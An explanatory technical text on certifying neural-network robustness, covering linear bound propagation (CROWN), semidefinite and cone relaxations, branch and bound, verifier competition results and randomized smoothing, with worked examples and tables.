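A linear program can use all three inequalities at once. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) presents a faster method, CROWN, which keeps the upper line but uses a single lower line h ≥ ay, valid for any slope a between 0 and 1. The area between this line and the ReLU is (al² + (1 − a)u²)/2. CROWN minimizes this area by setting a = 1 when u is larger than |l| and a = 0 when u is smaller. A later version, α-CROWN, improves the slopes by gradient ascent on the final bound. Every slope it tries is valid,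 so one can stop at any point and keep the best bound found.

To bound a lead from below, CROWN works backward:

1. Write the lead as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's outputs.
2. Replace each output that has a positive weight with its lower line, and each output that has a negative weight with its upper line.
3. Substitute the affine formula for each y, which gives a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, and repeat until only the input x remains.

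The result is a linear function g·x + c that lies below the lead everywhere in the ball. Its minimum over an ℓp ball around x₀ is

g·x₀ + c − ε‖g‖_q, where 1/p + 1/q = 1

As with a linear classifier, ‖g‖_q is the sum of the absolute values of g's entries for an ℓ∞ ball and the Euclidean length of g for an ℓ2 ball.

In the one-input example, both ReLUs stay active for ε up to 1.5. The backward pass then gives (x + 2) − (x + 1.5) = 0.5, and the x that defeated the intervals cancels. At ε = 1.8 the second ReLU is unstable, with l = −0.3 and u = 3.3. Its output has a negative weight in the margin, so the upper line 0.917(x + 1.8) replaces it:

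margin ≥ (x + 2) − 0.917(x + 1.8) = 0.083x + 0.35

The minimum is 0.2, at x = −1.8, which is also the true minimum of the margin. The same calculation gives 2 − ε for any ε between 1.5 and 2, so linear bounds certify every radius below 2, the true robustness radius. Linear bounds are rarely exact in larger networks, where many unstable ReLUs feed into one another.

The backward pass needs the bounds l and u for every hidden neuron, so CROWN first runs a similar pass for each neuron, starting from the first layer. For m layers of n neurons, the total work grows as m²n³, compared with mn² for a forward pass. Doubling the width therefore multiplies the work by eight, and doubling the depth by four.

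Zhang and colleagues tested CROWN on a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with seven layers of 1,024 neurons. The average certified radius against one randomly chosen wrong class per image was 0.075 in ℓ2 and 0.0017 in ℓ∞. Both radii were 26% larger than with Fast-Lin, an earlier method that gives the upper and lower lines the same slope. CROWN took about 20 seconds per image on one processor core. It also handles curved activations such as tanh and the sigmoid by using tangents and chords as the bounding lines, which takes about 20% more computation.

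### From a yes-or-no test to a radius

For a linear classifier, ε appears once in the bound, so one can solve for the radius directly. In CROWN's bound, l, u and the slopes of the lines all change with ε, and no simple formula gives the largest radius that passes. Zhang and colleagues find it by bisection, recomputing all the bounds at each radius they test. With linear bounds on the one-input example and a starting interval from 0 to 3, the search runs as follows:

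| Radius tested | Lower bound on the margin | Interval afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 to 3 |
| 2.25 | −0.25 | 1.5 to 2.25 |
| 1.875 | 0.125 | 1.875 to 2.25 |
| 2.0625 | −0.0625 | 1.875 to 2.0625 |

The certified radius after four tests is 1.875, the lower end of the interval. A failed test here is not a counterexample, so the true radius may be larger than the upper end. The same search with IBP would converge to 0.25. With more than two classes, one repeats the search for each wrong class and keeps the smallest result.

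The lower end of the bisection interval may be smaller than the largest radius that the method could prove. CROWN's rule for choosing slopes can switch a line from a = 0 to a = 1 as ε grows, so its bound may not always decrease. Bisection may therefore discard a range that contains a larger radius CROWN could have certified.

Bisection uses only the sign of each bound, but its size is also informative. *Adaptive Certified Training* uses Brent's method, which combines bisection with interpolation, to find the radius at which the IBP bound on the margin crosses zero. The method usually located the radius to within about 0.01% in two to four iterations, where bisection would need about 14. The theory behind it requires the bound to change continuously and strictly monotonically with the radius, which IBP bounds did in practice.

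### Relaxations that link neurons to one another

The triangle relaxation treats each unstable ReLU separately, so it can allow several neurons to reach high values that no single input would produce together. Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, illustrate this with two neurons that share two inputs:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂), h₂ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

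Suppose the margin is 1 − h₁ − h₂ and the centre is x₁ = x₂ = 0. Within ℓ∞ distance ε, the sum h₁ + h₂ is at most 2ε, so the true radius is 0.5. IBP bounds each neuron separately by 2ε, for a total of 4ε, so it certifies radii below 0.25. Linear bounds use the upper line (y + 2ε)/2 for each neuron, where y is the neuron's input. The two lines add up to x₁ + 2ε, which is at most 3ε, so linear bounds certify radii below 0.333.

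Semidefinite relaxations start from an exact description of the ReLU:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h(h − y) = 0

The equation forces h to be either 0 or y, and the inequalities make it the larger of the two. Raghunathan and colleagues collect the number 1, the inputs and the hidden outputs in a list v, and form the matrix P = vvᵀ of all their pairwise products. Every constraint is linear in the entries of P. The hard part is now the requirement that P have rank one, meaning that its entries are the products of a single list. The relaxation replaces that requirement with the weaker one that P be positive semidefinite (have no negative eigenvalues), which makes the problem convex.

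Each entry of such a matrix is a dot product between two vectors, so in effect the relaxation replaces each number with a vector. The ReLU constraints then give h ≤ (y + ‖y‖)/2, where ‖y‖ is the length of the vector for y. In the example, the vectors for x₁ and x₂ have length at most ε. Those for x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ are the diagonals of the parallelogram that they span, and the lengths of the diagonals add up to at most 2√2 ε. Hence

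h₁ + h₂ ≤ x₁ + √2 ε ≤ (1 + √2)ε ≈ 2.41ε

and the relaxation certifies radii below 0.414.

Second-order cone relaxations add some of these links to the triangle relaxation. In the version by Maleki, Sadig and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Robustness via Sparse Second-Order Cone Relaxations*, new variables stand for selected products of inputs and neurons. For each selected pair a and b, the square of the variable for ab cannot exceed the product of those for a² and b². Further linear constraints come from the known range of each factor. With every pair selected, the constraints in the example imply

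h₁² ≤ 2ε² + 2εx₂ and h₂² ≤ 2ε² − 2εx₂

Raising x₂ to allow a larger h₁ lowers the limit on h₂. The sum is at most 2√2 ε, or about 2.83ε, which certifies radii below 0.354.

| Method | Certifies radii below | How the cost grows |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.25 | about two forward passes |
| Linear bounds (CROWN) | 0.333 | m²n³ for m layers of n neurons |
| Second-order cone | 0.354 | about (N + Q)³ per solver step, for N inputs and neurons and Q selected products |
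| Semidefinite | 0.414 | up to N⁶ in time and N⁴ in memory with a standard solver |
| Exact search | 0.5 | exponential in the worst case |

Maleki and colleagues prove that the semidefinite bound is at least as tight as the cone bound, and the cone bound at least as tight as the linear program's, if all three use the same neuron limits and linear constraints. That condition matters because, as Raghunathan and colleagues note, the triangle relaxation is tighter than their semidefinite relaxation for a ReLU taken alone.

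Maleki and colleagues compared three verifiers on an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The linear program certified 12% of images, the cone relaxation 52% and the semidefinite relaxation 86%. Attacks showed that at most 90% could be robust. The cone relaxation took about a thousandth of the semidefinite verifier's time. The experiments on convolutional networks used at most 32 products per hidden layer.

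The benefit of linking neurons depends heavily on how the network was trained. On an adversarially trained MNIST network, Raghunathan and colleagues certified 82% of images, while the linear program certified none. On another network, trained to make the linear program's bound tight, their method certified 80% and the linear program certified 78%.

Under the growth rates in the table, doubling the number of neurons multiplies a standard semidefinite solver's time by up to 64 and its memory by 16. *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming* (Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2020) presents a solver whose memory use grows only linearly, because it never stores the matrix. Each iteration needs only a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network. Any intermediate solution gives a valid bound, so the solver can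 stop as soon as the bound is good enough. On an adversarially trained convolutional network for CIFAR-10, it raised certified accuracy at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255 to 40%, from 6% with linear programming.

### Why linear bounds are loose in ℓ2

CROWN's closed formula covers any ℓp ball, but its bounds can be far looser in ℓ2 than in ℓ∞. Chiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *SDP-CROWN*, trace the problem to the lines that replace the ReLUs. Take the sum ReLU(x₁) + ReLU(x₂) on a disc of radius 1 around zero. Each coordinate ranges from −1 to 1, so the two upper lines add up to

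(x₁ + x₂)/2 + 1

This is the best linear bound on the surrounding square, where x₁ and x₂ can both equal 1. Because they can't both equal 1 on the disc, the bound still holds there if the constant is lowered from 1 to 1/√2. This lowers the bound's maximum on the disc from 1.71 to 1.41, the true maximum of the sum. With n coordinates, the constant can shrink by a factor of up to √n, or about 55 for a CIFAR-10 image.

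SDP-CROWN derives the smaller constant from a semidefinite relaxation but adds only one parameter per layer, so the computation still scales like bound propagation. Chiu and colleagues tested it on a CIFAR-10 network with 65,000 neurons, at an ℓ2 radius of 8/255. It certified 63.5% of images, compared with 2.5% for α-CROWN and 6% for the best version with branch and bound, which splits the problem into cases. Attacks showed that at most 72.5% of the images were robust at this radius. Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants certified 47.5% in about a second, though the comparison favours this method because they had trained the network to have a small Lipschitz bound. For an ℓ2 radius, it is therefore worth trying the Lipschitz calculation before a much slower verifier designed for ℓ∞.

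### What current tools accept

The annual verification competition gives a good picture of the available software. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes 13 tools, most of which build on bound propagation or related ways of enclosing a network's outputs. The table shows how much their coverage varies.

| Tool | Place in 2026 | Networks and operations supported |
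|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | fully connected, convolutional, residual, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, tanh, sigmoid, trigonometric functions, pooling |
| PyRAT | 3 | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent and transformer networks; ReLU, sigmoid, softmax |
| NNV | 5 | fully connected, convolutional, recurrent, image segmentation and graph networks |
| Bright | 7 | fully connected and convolutional networks with ReLU |
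| nnenum | 11 | ReLU networks, including convolutional ones, with some support for residual connections |

The second-placed tool, vibecheck, combines several of these techniques. Its developers built it in two months with an AI coding assistant. The ninth-placed tool, SuperSimple, suits someone who wants a quick first answer. It searches for a counterexample, then tries only CROWN and α-CROWN.

Transformers are on the list even though standard attention has no finite Lipschitz constant over all inputs. Bound propagation needs limits only inside the ball, where attention's outputs are bounded. But the networks in the competition's vision transformer benchmark have only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, while the competition's largest convolutional network, the older image classifier VGG-16, has 138 million. The tools may not be able to certify every network in the competition at a useful radius.

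*NNV3* (Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues, 2026) introduces version 3 of NNV, which adds support for graph networks, video and three-dimensional scans, and can also verify a network whose weights change slightly. For problems too large for its sound methods, NNV offers a mode with only probabilistic guarantees, so anyone using the tool for a certified radius needs to record which mode produced the result.

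Verification tools support the ℓ∞ norm best. Competition specifications usually give each input coordinate a lower and an upper limit, which describes an ℓ∞ ball exactly but not an ℓ2 ball. Some tools accept ℓ2 balls through their own interfaces, as α,β-CROWN did in the experiments by Chiu and colleagues. The first version of the shared specification language, VNN-LIB, also lacked a precise syntax and semantics, according to *VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026). The new version defines both and adds nonlinear operations, which should let users state an ℓ2 ball directly. Most of the 2026 competition benchmarks came in both versions, and the organisers aim to use only the new one from 2027.

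## Spending more verification time to certify a larger radius

When a relaxation fails to certify a radius, a verifier can spend more time tightening the relaxation, or splitting the problem into cases and bounding each one separately. Given enough time, splitting settles any robustness question about a ReLU network, but the time needed can grow exponentially.

### Better slopes, more cases, extra constraints

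Take a network with one input x and the margin

margin = 0.5 + ReLU(x) − x

For positive x the last two terms cancel and the margin is 0.5. For negative x it is 0.5 − x, which is larger. The prediction never changes, so the true robust radius is infinite.

Between −ε and ε the ReLU is unstable. Replacing it with a lower line of slope a gives

margin ≥ 0.5 − (1 − a)ε

With a = 0, the bound is positive only for ε below 0.5. CROWN's area rule doesn't help here, because on a symmetric interval every slope leaves the same area. α-CROWN can certify larger radii by raising the slope. With a = 0.5 it certifies every radius below 1, and with a = 1 it certifies every radius.

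Splitting the neuron also works. If x ≥ 0, the ReLU equals x and the margin is 0.5. If x ≤ 0, the ReLU is zero and the margin is 0.5 − x, which is at least 0.5. The margin is therefore at least 0.5 for any ε.

The second case needs the condition x ≤ 0, since 0.5 − x can fall to 0.5 − ε on the whole interval. A method called β-CROWN builds such conditions into the bound. When x ≤ 0, adding βx for any β ≥ 0 can only lower the expression, so

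margin ≥ 0.5 − x + βx

and β = 1 gives 0.5. In this example one could simply shrink the input interval, but a condition on a hidden neuron rarely corresponds to a smaller box of inputs.

Better slopes are not always enough. In the earlier two-neuron example, with margin 1 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − ReLU(x₁ − x₂), linear bounds certified only radii below 0.333, although the true radius is 0.5. Both ReLUs have negative weights, so the bound uses only their upper lines, which have no adjustable slope. Call a ReLU "on" when its input is positive and "off" otherwise. Three cases then close the gap:

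- If the first ReLU is off, the second is at most 2ε.
- If the first is on and the second off, their sum is x₁ + x₂, at most 2ε.
- If both are on, their sum is 2x₁, again at most 2ε.

The margin is therefore at least 1 − 2ε, which certifies every radius below 0.5.

A cutting plane is an extra inequality that every real input satisfies but some solutions of the relaxation violate. Here, adding h₁ + h₂ ≤ 2ε for the two ReLU outputs would make the linear bound exact without any splitting. Such inequalities are hard to find, but the search itself can supply some. Once a verifier has ruled out counterexamples with both ReLUs on, it can require at least one to be off for the rest of the search.

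Branch and bound organises the splitting:

1. Bound the margin over the whole ball, and stop if the bound is positive.
2. Otherwise pick an unstable neuron and create one case with it on and one with it off.
3. Bound the margin in each case and discard the cases with a positive bound.
4. Search the remaining cases for a counterexample, and split them again if there is none.

The radius is certified when no cases remain. A case with every neuron fixed is linear, so a linear program can settle it exactly, which makes the method complete. For networks with few inputs, another option is to split the input box itself. Halving every side gives 32 boxes for five inputs, but 2³⁰⁷² for a CIFAR-10 image.

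Mixed-integer programming hands the search to a general-purpose solver. For a ReLU with input y between l and u and output h, it adds a variable b that must be 0 or 1:

h ≥ 0, h ≥ y, h ≤ ub, h ≤ y − l(1 − b)

Setting b = 1 forces h = y, and setting b = 0 forces h = 0. If b may take any value between 0 and 1, the constraints reduce to the triangle relaxation. The solver starts from that relaxation and branches on b. Tighter limits l and u shrink the triangles and show that some neurons are stable and need no b. Ladner and colleagues describe how the verifier α,β-CROWN uses this method for smaller networks, with limits from α-CROWN. For larger networks, it combines optimised slopes, cutting planes and branch and bound on a GPU.

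### How many cases there can be

With k unstable neurons, there are up to 2ᵏ combinations of on and off. A verifier that bounds a million cases per second would need 18 minutes to check every combination for 30 unstable neurons and 36 years for 50. In practice it rarely checks them all, because a positive bound on one case also covers every case that splitting it further would create.

A larger radius makes more neurons unstable. Suppose a first-layer neuron has input y₀ at the centre of an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, and the absolute values of its weights add up to w. Its input ranges from y₀ − wε to y₀ + wε, so it is unstable for every ε above |y₀|/w. If y₀ = 0.3 and w = 10, this threshold is 0.03. Input ranges in deeper layers also widen as ε grows. Doubling the number of unstable neurons squares the number of possible cases.

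Maleki and colleagues ran into this limit with two small convolutional networks for MNIST, trained to be certifiable at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. At that radius, α,β-CROWN certified 94% and 93% of 300 images. At 0.15, it ran out of memory on a 12 GB GPU, even with smaller batches. A cone relaxation, whose size does not grow during the search, finished but certified only 8% and 7%. Attacks at 0.15 failed on only 32% and 34% of the images, and many of these may be robust but uncertified. More memory or other settings might have let α,β-CROWN finish.

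The number of unstable neurons also depends on how the network is written. If a neuron's input y is always positive, the neuron outputs y. The expression c + ReLU(y − c) − ReLU(c − y) also equals y, but both of its neurons are unstable if c lies within y's range. ReLUSplitter, a benchmark described by Ladner and colleagues, makes networks harder to verify by destabilising neurons without changing the function. The true radius stays the same, but proving it can take longer.

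Katz, Barrett and colleagues proved in 2017 that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete, where verifying means deciding whether any input in a given region produces an output in a given region. The proof encodes 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses such as "p or q or not r".

A network with one hidden layer is enough for such an encoding. Each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1. When the inputs are all 0 or 1, ReLU(r − p − q) is 1 if the clause above is false and 0 if it is true. The first output is 1 minus the sum of these terms over all clauses, so for such inputs it reaches 1 only when every clause holds. The second output is the sum of x − ReLU(2x − 1) over the inputs. Each term is zero at 0 and 1 and positive in between, so requiring this output to be at most zero rules out fractional inputs. The formula has a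 solution exactly when some input makes the first output 1 and the second at most zero.

A fast exact verifier would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly, and with it every other problem in NP. Unless P = NP, no exact verifier can run in polynomial time on every network, but this worst-case limit doesn't rule out fast verification of particular networks. The 2026 verification competition included 100 networks built from random 3-SAT formulas with 2 to 100 variables. Ladner and colleagues report that four tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all of them, with a time limit of about 100 seconds each.

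### Proved, refuted or unknown

A verifier with a time limit proves the radius, refutes it with a counterexample, or returns "unknown". In a bisection search, an "unknown" result changes neither bound on the true radius. The search usually tries a smaller radius next, so the certified radius depends on the time limit and the hardware, and any report of it should state both.

Radii close to the true robustness radius take up most of the verification time. Well below it, the first bound is often enough to certify the radius, and well above it, an attack usually finds a counterexample. Just below it, the smallest margin in the ball is barely positive, so the bounds have to be nearly exact. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per query, ten queries that time out take almost three hours for a single image.

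Ladner and colleagues describe a test of α,β-CROWN with that limit on six networks trained for certification, using 10,000 test images for each. It timed out on 2,994 of the 60,000 checks, which adds up to about 35 days of computation without an answer. For two CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, the results were:

| Network | Certified accuracy | Timed out | Certified accuracy if every timeout were robust |
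|---|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer network | 66.04% | 6.58% | 72.62% |
| Wider version | 60.28% | 14.33% | 74.61% |

The wider network has the lower certified accuracy, but it may be the more robust of the two.

A complete verifier stopped early can certify fewer images than an incomplete one. In the MNIST tests at radius 0.1, Maleki and colleagues gave α,β-CROWN 120 seconds per property and at most 10,000 cases. The cone relaxation certified about one percentage point more images on both networks. It averaged 43 seconds per image on MNIST, compared with 40 for α,β-CROWN. On CIFAR-10 it took about 305 seconds, compared with 120 for α,β-CROWN.

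### What verifiers can solve within a time limit

VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, gives each tool a network, a property to check and a time limit. A proof or valid counterexample earns 10 points, an answer of "unknown" earns none, and a wrong answer loses 150. Organisers run the tools on cloud machines of equal price. In 2026, most teams chose a machine with a 24 GB GPU.

α,β-CROWN won in both 2025 and 2026. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, list NeuralSAT second and PyRAT third. In 2026, α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94%. The newcomer vibecheck solved 92%, PyRAT 79% and NeuralSAT 78%. Almost a third of the problems came from safeNLP, a benchmark of tiny sentence classifiers. Without it, α,β-CROWN's share is 91%.

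SuperSimple, which never splits, solved 46% of the instances. It found 1,007 counterexamples and 544 proofs, while α,β-CROWN found 1,182 counterexamples and 1,982 proofs. The extra methods in α,β-CROWN therefore helped mostly with proofs. The comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of splitting because SuperSimple ran without a GPU.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Time limit per problem | Solved by α,β-CROWN | Solved by SuperSimple |
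|---|---|---|---|---|
| safeNLP, sentences | 4,000 | 20 s | 100% | 76.2% |
| ACAS Xu, aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 116 s | 100% | 49.5% |
| Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | 68,000–76,000 | 100 s | 61.5% | 0% |
| Residual networks, CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 s | 80.0% | 16.5% |
| Residual network, TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 100 s | 88.5% | 17.5% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 138 million | 20 min on average | 100% | 0% |

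Parameter count is a poor predictor of how hard a network is to verify. The transformers have about 2,000 times fewer parameters than VGG-16, yet α,β-CROWN failed to solve more than a third of their problems at an ℓ∞ radius of 1/255. Some of the VGG-16 problems, by contrast, perturb a single pixel.

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could certify, so their shares do not describe randomly chosen test images but directly test what more verification adds. α,β-CROWN proved robustness for 127 of 200 CIFAR-100 images and 139 of 200 TinyImageNet images. It found counterexamples for another 33 CIFAR-100 images and 38 TinyImageNet images, which no amount of verification time could have certified at the tested radius.

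Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer problems. However, the benchmark may not expose a verifier that wrongly reports proofs, because its proposers had removed images with known counterexamples.

The hardest image benchmark had 60 problems from the six-network test with the 1,000-second limit, including 18 that had timed out. With an average limit of six minutes per problem, α,β-CROWN solved 38, vibecheck solved 33, and SuperSimple solved 11, all by finding counterexamples.

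### Trying a fast verifier first

Verifiers differ in how many problems they solve and in which ones. *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in NNV*, a chapter of a Leiden University thesis, compared leading verifiers and found that they strongly complemented one another. For example, nnenum and PeregriNN each solved many problems that the other could not.

A cascade uses this by running verifiers from fastest to slowest and stopping at the first proof. If every verifier is sound, so is the cascade, and it certifies at least as many images as its best member. Suppose the fast verifier takes time T₁ per image and certifies a share c, and the slow one takes T₂. The average time is then

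T₁ + (1 − c)T₂

which is less than T₂ only if T₁ is below cT₂.

Maleki and Adibi tested a cascade that runs a linear program first, then a semidefinite verifier on the images the linear program can't certify. They used an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 500 neurons, an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1 and a six-core CPU. The semidefinite verifier alone certified 88% of images and took an average of 329 minutes per image. The linear program alone certified 42%, and the cascade certified the same 88% as the semidefinite verifier in an average of 191 minutes. For a network trained to suit the linear program, which certified 82%, the cascade's average fell to 59 minutes. Both cascade averages equal 329 minutes multiplied by the share of images the linear program didn't certify, so they look like calculations that assume those images take no longer than average.

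A cascade can also waste time. At radius 0.25, Maleki and Adibi tried two looser versions of the semidefinite verifier before the full one. The first took 18 minutes and certified nothing. The second took 66 minutes and certified 22%, and the full version certified no more than that. The cascade averaged 206 minutes, against 156 for the full verifier alone. Stopping at the second version would have been better, because it matched the full one's certified share at every radius from 0.1 to 0.25 in less than half the time.

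In October 2026, Maleki and colleagues applied the idea to each wrong class separately. An MNIST image has nine wrong classes, and the semidefinite verifier needs roughly 35 minutes for each. If faster methods rule out seven of them, only two need the slow one. The cascade also gives up on an image as soon as the last verifier fails on any class. Their results are again for a network with 500 hidden neurons, at radius 0.1 on a six-core CPU:

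| Method | Certified | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|
| Cone relaxation | 52.31% | 0.31 |
| Cascade by class: linear, cone, semidefinite | 86.15% | 70.61 |
| Same cascade with a simplified semidefinite stage | 86.15% | 45.06 |
| Semidefinite verifier alone | 86.15% | 328.98 |

The certified shares match 34 and 56 images out of 65, so the sample was probably small. The average semidefinite runtime is also identical to the February paper's, to a hundredth of a minute, although the certified share differs. The sizes of the savings are therefore uncertain. Maleki and colleagues did not report α,β-CROWN on this network, so it is unclear whether branch and bound would have been faster.

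Even so, the returns on extra verification time diminish steeply. The cone relaxation certifies about half the images in 19 seconds each, while the full cascade takes another 70 minutes per image to certify a further 34% of the images. At most 90% of the images are robust, so even an exact verifier could add only about four percentage points.

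## Computing a radius by sampling noisy copies of the input

Randomized smoothing runs the network on noisy copies of the input and computes the certified radius from the fraction of copies assigned to the most common class. It works on networks of any size and design because it needs only the network's outputs, whereas a verifier has to account for every neuron.

### From vote share to radius

Let f be the base classifier, meaning the original network. The smoothed classifier g returns the class that f is most likely to output on a noisy copy of x:

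g(x) = the class c with the largest probability P(f(x + ε) = c)

Each coordinate of ε is an independent Gaussian number with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. Suppose there are two classes, A and B, and f outputs A with probability p > ½. Cohen and colleagues prove that g then returns A at every point closer to x than

R = σ Φ⁻¹(p)

Here Φ(t) is the probability that a number drawn from a standard Gaussian is at most t, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Since Φ(1) = 0.841 and Φ(2) = 0.977, a vote share of 84.1% certifies a radius of σ, and 97.7% certifies 2σ.

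To prove this, fix a perturbation δ and ask how small A's probability at x + δ could be, given only that it is p at x. The noisy copies of x + δ have the same distribution as those of x, shifted by δ. At any point z, the density of the shifted distribution divided by that of the original is

exp( δ·(z − x)/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) )

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ, and it grows with that distance. The worst-case base classifier outputs A on a region that has probability p around x and the smallest possible probability around x + δ. That region consists of the points with the lowest ratios, which all lie on one side of a flat boundary perpendicular to δ:

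output A where δ·(z − x) ≤ σ‖δ‖ Φ⁻¹(p), and B elsewhere

Any other region with probability p around x replaces some of these points with points that have higher ratios, so its probability around x + δ is at least as large. This is the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

The worst case is therefore a linear classifier whose boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. Shifting the noise by ‖δ‖ towards that boundary lowers A's probability from p to

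Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ )

For the worst-case base classifier, the probability of A on noisy copies of the perturbed input stays above ½ as long as ‖δ‖ < σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other base classifier with the same p gives A at least as much probability, so g still returns A.

For a linear base classifier, the formula gives the true robust radius at any noise level. For an input at distance 4 from the boundary, A wins 84.1% of the votes when σ = 4, and the radius is 4 × 1 = 4. When σ = 2, A wins 97.7% of the votes, and the radius is 2 × 2 = 4.

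### More than two classes

With more classes, let p_A be the winner's probability and p_B the runner-up's. The radius is

R = (σ/2) ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) )

The runner-up's share of the votes, p_B, is at most 1 − p_A. Substituting 1 − p_A for p_B in the full formula gives the shorter formula σΦ⁻¹(p_A), whose radius is always valid but may be smaller than necessary. If A has 60% of the votes and no other class has more than 10%, the full formula gives 0.77σ and the shorter one gives 0.25σ.

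Salman and colleagues derive the same formula from a Lipschitz constant. If p(x) is the smoothed probability of one class at x and φ is the derivative of Φ, then for any base classifier, p(x) changes by at most φ(Φ⁻¹(p))/σ per unit of distance. The linear classifier above attains this rate. By the chain rule, the rate for Φ⁻¹(p(x)) is the rate for p(x) divided by φ(Φ⁻¹(p)), so Φ⁻¹(p(x)) has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/σ. As in the ordinary Lipschitz certificate, A's value can fall while B's rises, each at a rate of at most 1/σ, so the radius is the gap between them divided by 2/σ.

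Smoothing is thus a Lipschitz certificate in which the noise sets the constant and the weights are unconstrained. Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probabilities before measuring the gap allows a larger radius. Without this step, the radius could never exceed 1.25σ, even for a unanimous vote, because the probabilities can change by up to 0.4/σ per unit of distance.

Cohen and colleagues also prove that the formula is tight, meaning that R is the largest radius anyone can certify from p_A and p_B alone. For any perturbation longer than R, some base classifier has exactly those probabilities at x and still makes g's prediction change. Earlier analyses of smoothing by Lécuyer and colleagues and by Li and colleagues had underestimated this radius.

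The certified radius for a particular network can still be far smaller than its true robust radius. Consider a base classifier with one input that outputs B for inputs between −0.613 and 0.613 and A everywhere else, with σ = 1. At x = 0, A gets 54% of the votes, so the certified radius is 0.1. Moving x in either direction only increases A's share, so A has the majority everywhere and the true robust radius is infinite. Certifying a larger radius requires information about the network beyond its vote shares at x.

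### The certification procedure

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so one has to estimate it from a sample. The procedure that Cohen and colleagues call CERTIFY works as follows:

1. Run a small number of noisy copies through the base classifier, typically 100, and take the most frequent class as the guess.
2. Draw n fresh noisy copies, typically 100,000, and count the votes k for the guessed class.
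3. Compute a lower confidence bound on p that is too high with probability at most α.
4. If the bound is above ½, return the guessed class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(bound). Otherwise abstain.

The bound in step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson bound, the value of p at which k or more votes out of n would occur with probability exactly α.

The two samples have to be separate because a class that leads in one sample may lead partly by luck, and estimating its share from the same votes would count that luck as evidence. With fresh votes, the guarantee holds even if the guess is wrong, and a wrong guess usually makes the procedure abstain. The short formula in step 4 loses little in practice because most of the remaining votes tend to go to a single runner-up, as Cohen and colleagues found.

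The count n must include every noisy copy, even those the system discards, because the theorem applies to a class's share of all the copies. If a filter rejects nine copies out of ten because the network is not confident about them, and class A wins 90% of the rest, A's share is only 9%. Khilji, Furutanpey and Dustdar (2026), in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets*, examined a released system, AuditVotes, that divides by the retained votes. With a filter that kept about half the copies of CIFAR-10 images, this calculation gave 60% as the share of images correctly classified and certified at radius 0.5. A valid calculation for the same filtered classifier gave 32%, and smoothing without the filter gave 39%. In a set of 128 images, Khilji and colleagues confirmed 12 cases in which the label changed inside the reported radius. Dividing by the retained votes is safe if the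 retained inputs form a convex set, but a confidence filter does not ensure this.

Predicting a class without a radius takes far fewer copies, because the procedure only has to establish which class is ahead. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, the prediction procedure of Cohen and colleagues abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies, 4% with 1,000 and 1% with 10,000. Its accuracy rose only from 65% to 69%, since most of the abstentions were on images that the smoothed classifier gets wrong. An attacker can still cause abstentions inside the certified radius by finding a perturbation that makes the vote nearly even, because the certificate guarantees which class leads but not by how much.

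### What more samples buy

Suppose σ = 0.5, α = 0.001, and 99% of the votes go to one class at every sample size. With unlimited samples the radius would be 0.5 × Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 1.163.

| Samples n | Lower bound on p | Certified radius |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.911 | 0.675 |
| 1,000 | 0.976 | 0.989 |
| 10,000 | 0.987 | 1.106 |
| 100,000 | 0.989 | 1.145 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.990 | 1.157 |
| no limit | 0.990 | 1.163 |

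With 1,000 samples, the certified radius is 85% of its limit. Increasing the number of samples to 100,000 takes a hundred times as much computation and adds 0.156 to the radius. Further samples can add at most 0.018.

When the vote is unanimous there is no such limit, but the radius grows very slowly. If the true probability is p, all n votes agree with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the p for which pⁿ = α, so it equals α^(1/n), and the largest radius that n samples can certify is

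R = σ Φ⁻¹(α^(1/n))

For n = 100,000 and α = 0.001 the bound is 0.99993 and the ceiling is 3.81σ. Even a classifier that ignores its input, whose true radius is infinite, gets no more than this. Solving for n gives the number of unanimous votes that a given radius requires:

| Radius | Samples needed at α = 0.001 | Time per ImageNet image at the 2019 speed |
|---|---|---|
| 2σ | 300 | 0.3 seconds |
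| 3σ | 5,100 | 6 seconds |
| 4σ | 218,000 | 4 minutes |
| 5σ | 24 million | 7 hours |

The times assume the rate Cohen and colleagues reported, 110 seconds for 100,000 copies. They also say that a radius of 4σ needs about 100,000 copies, which is right only to an order of magnitude.

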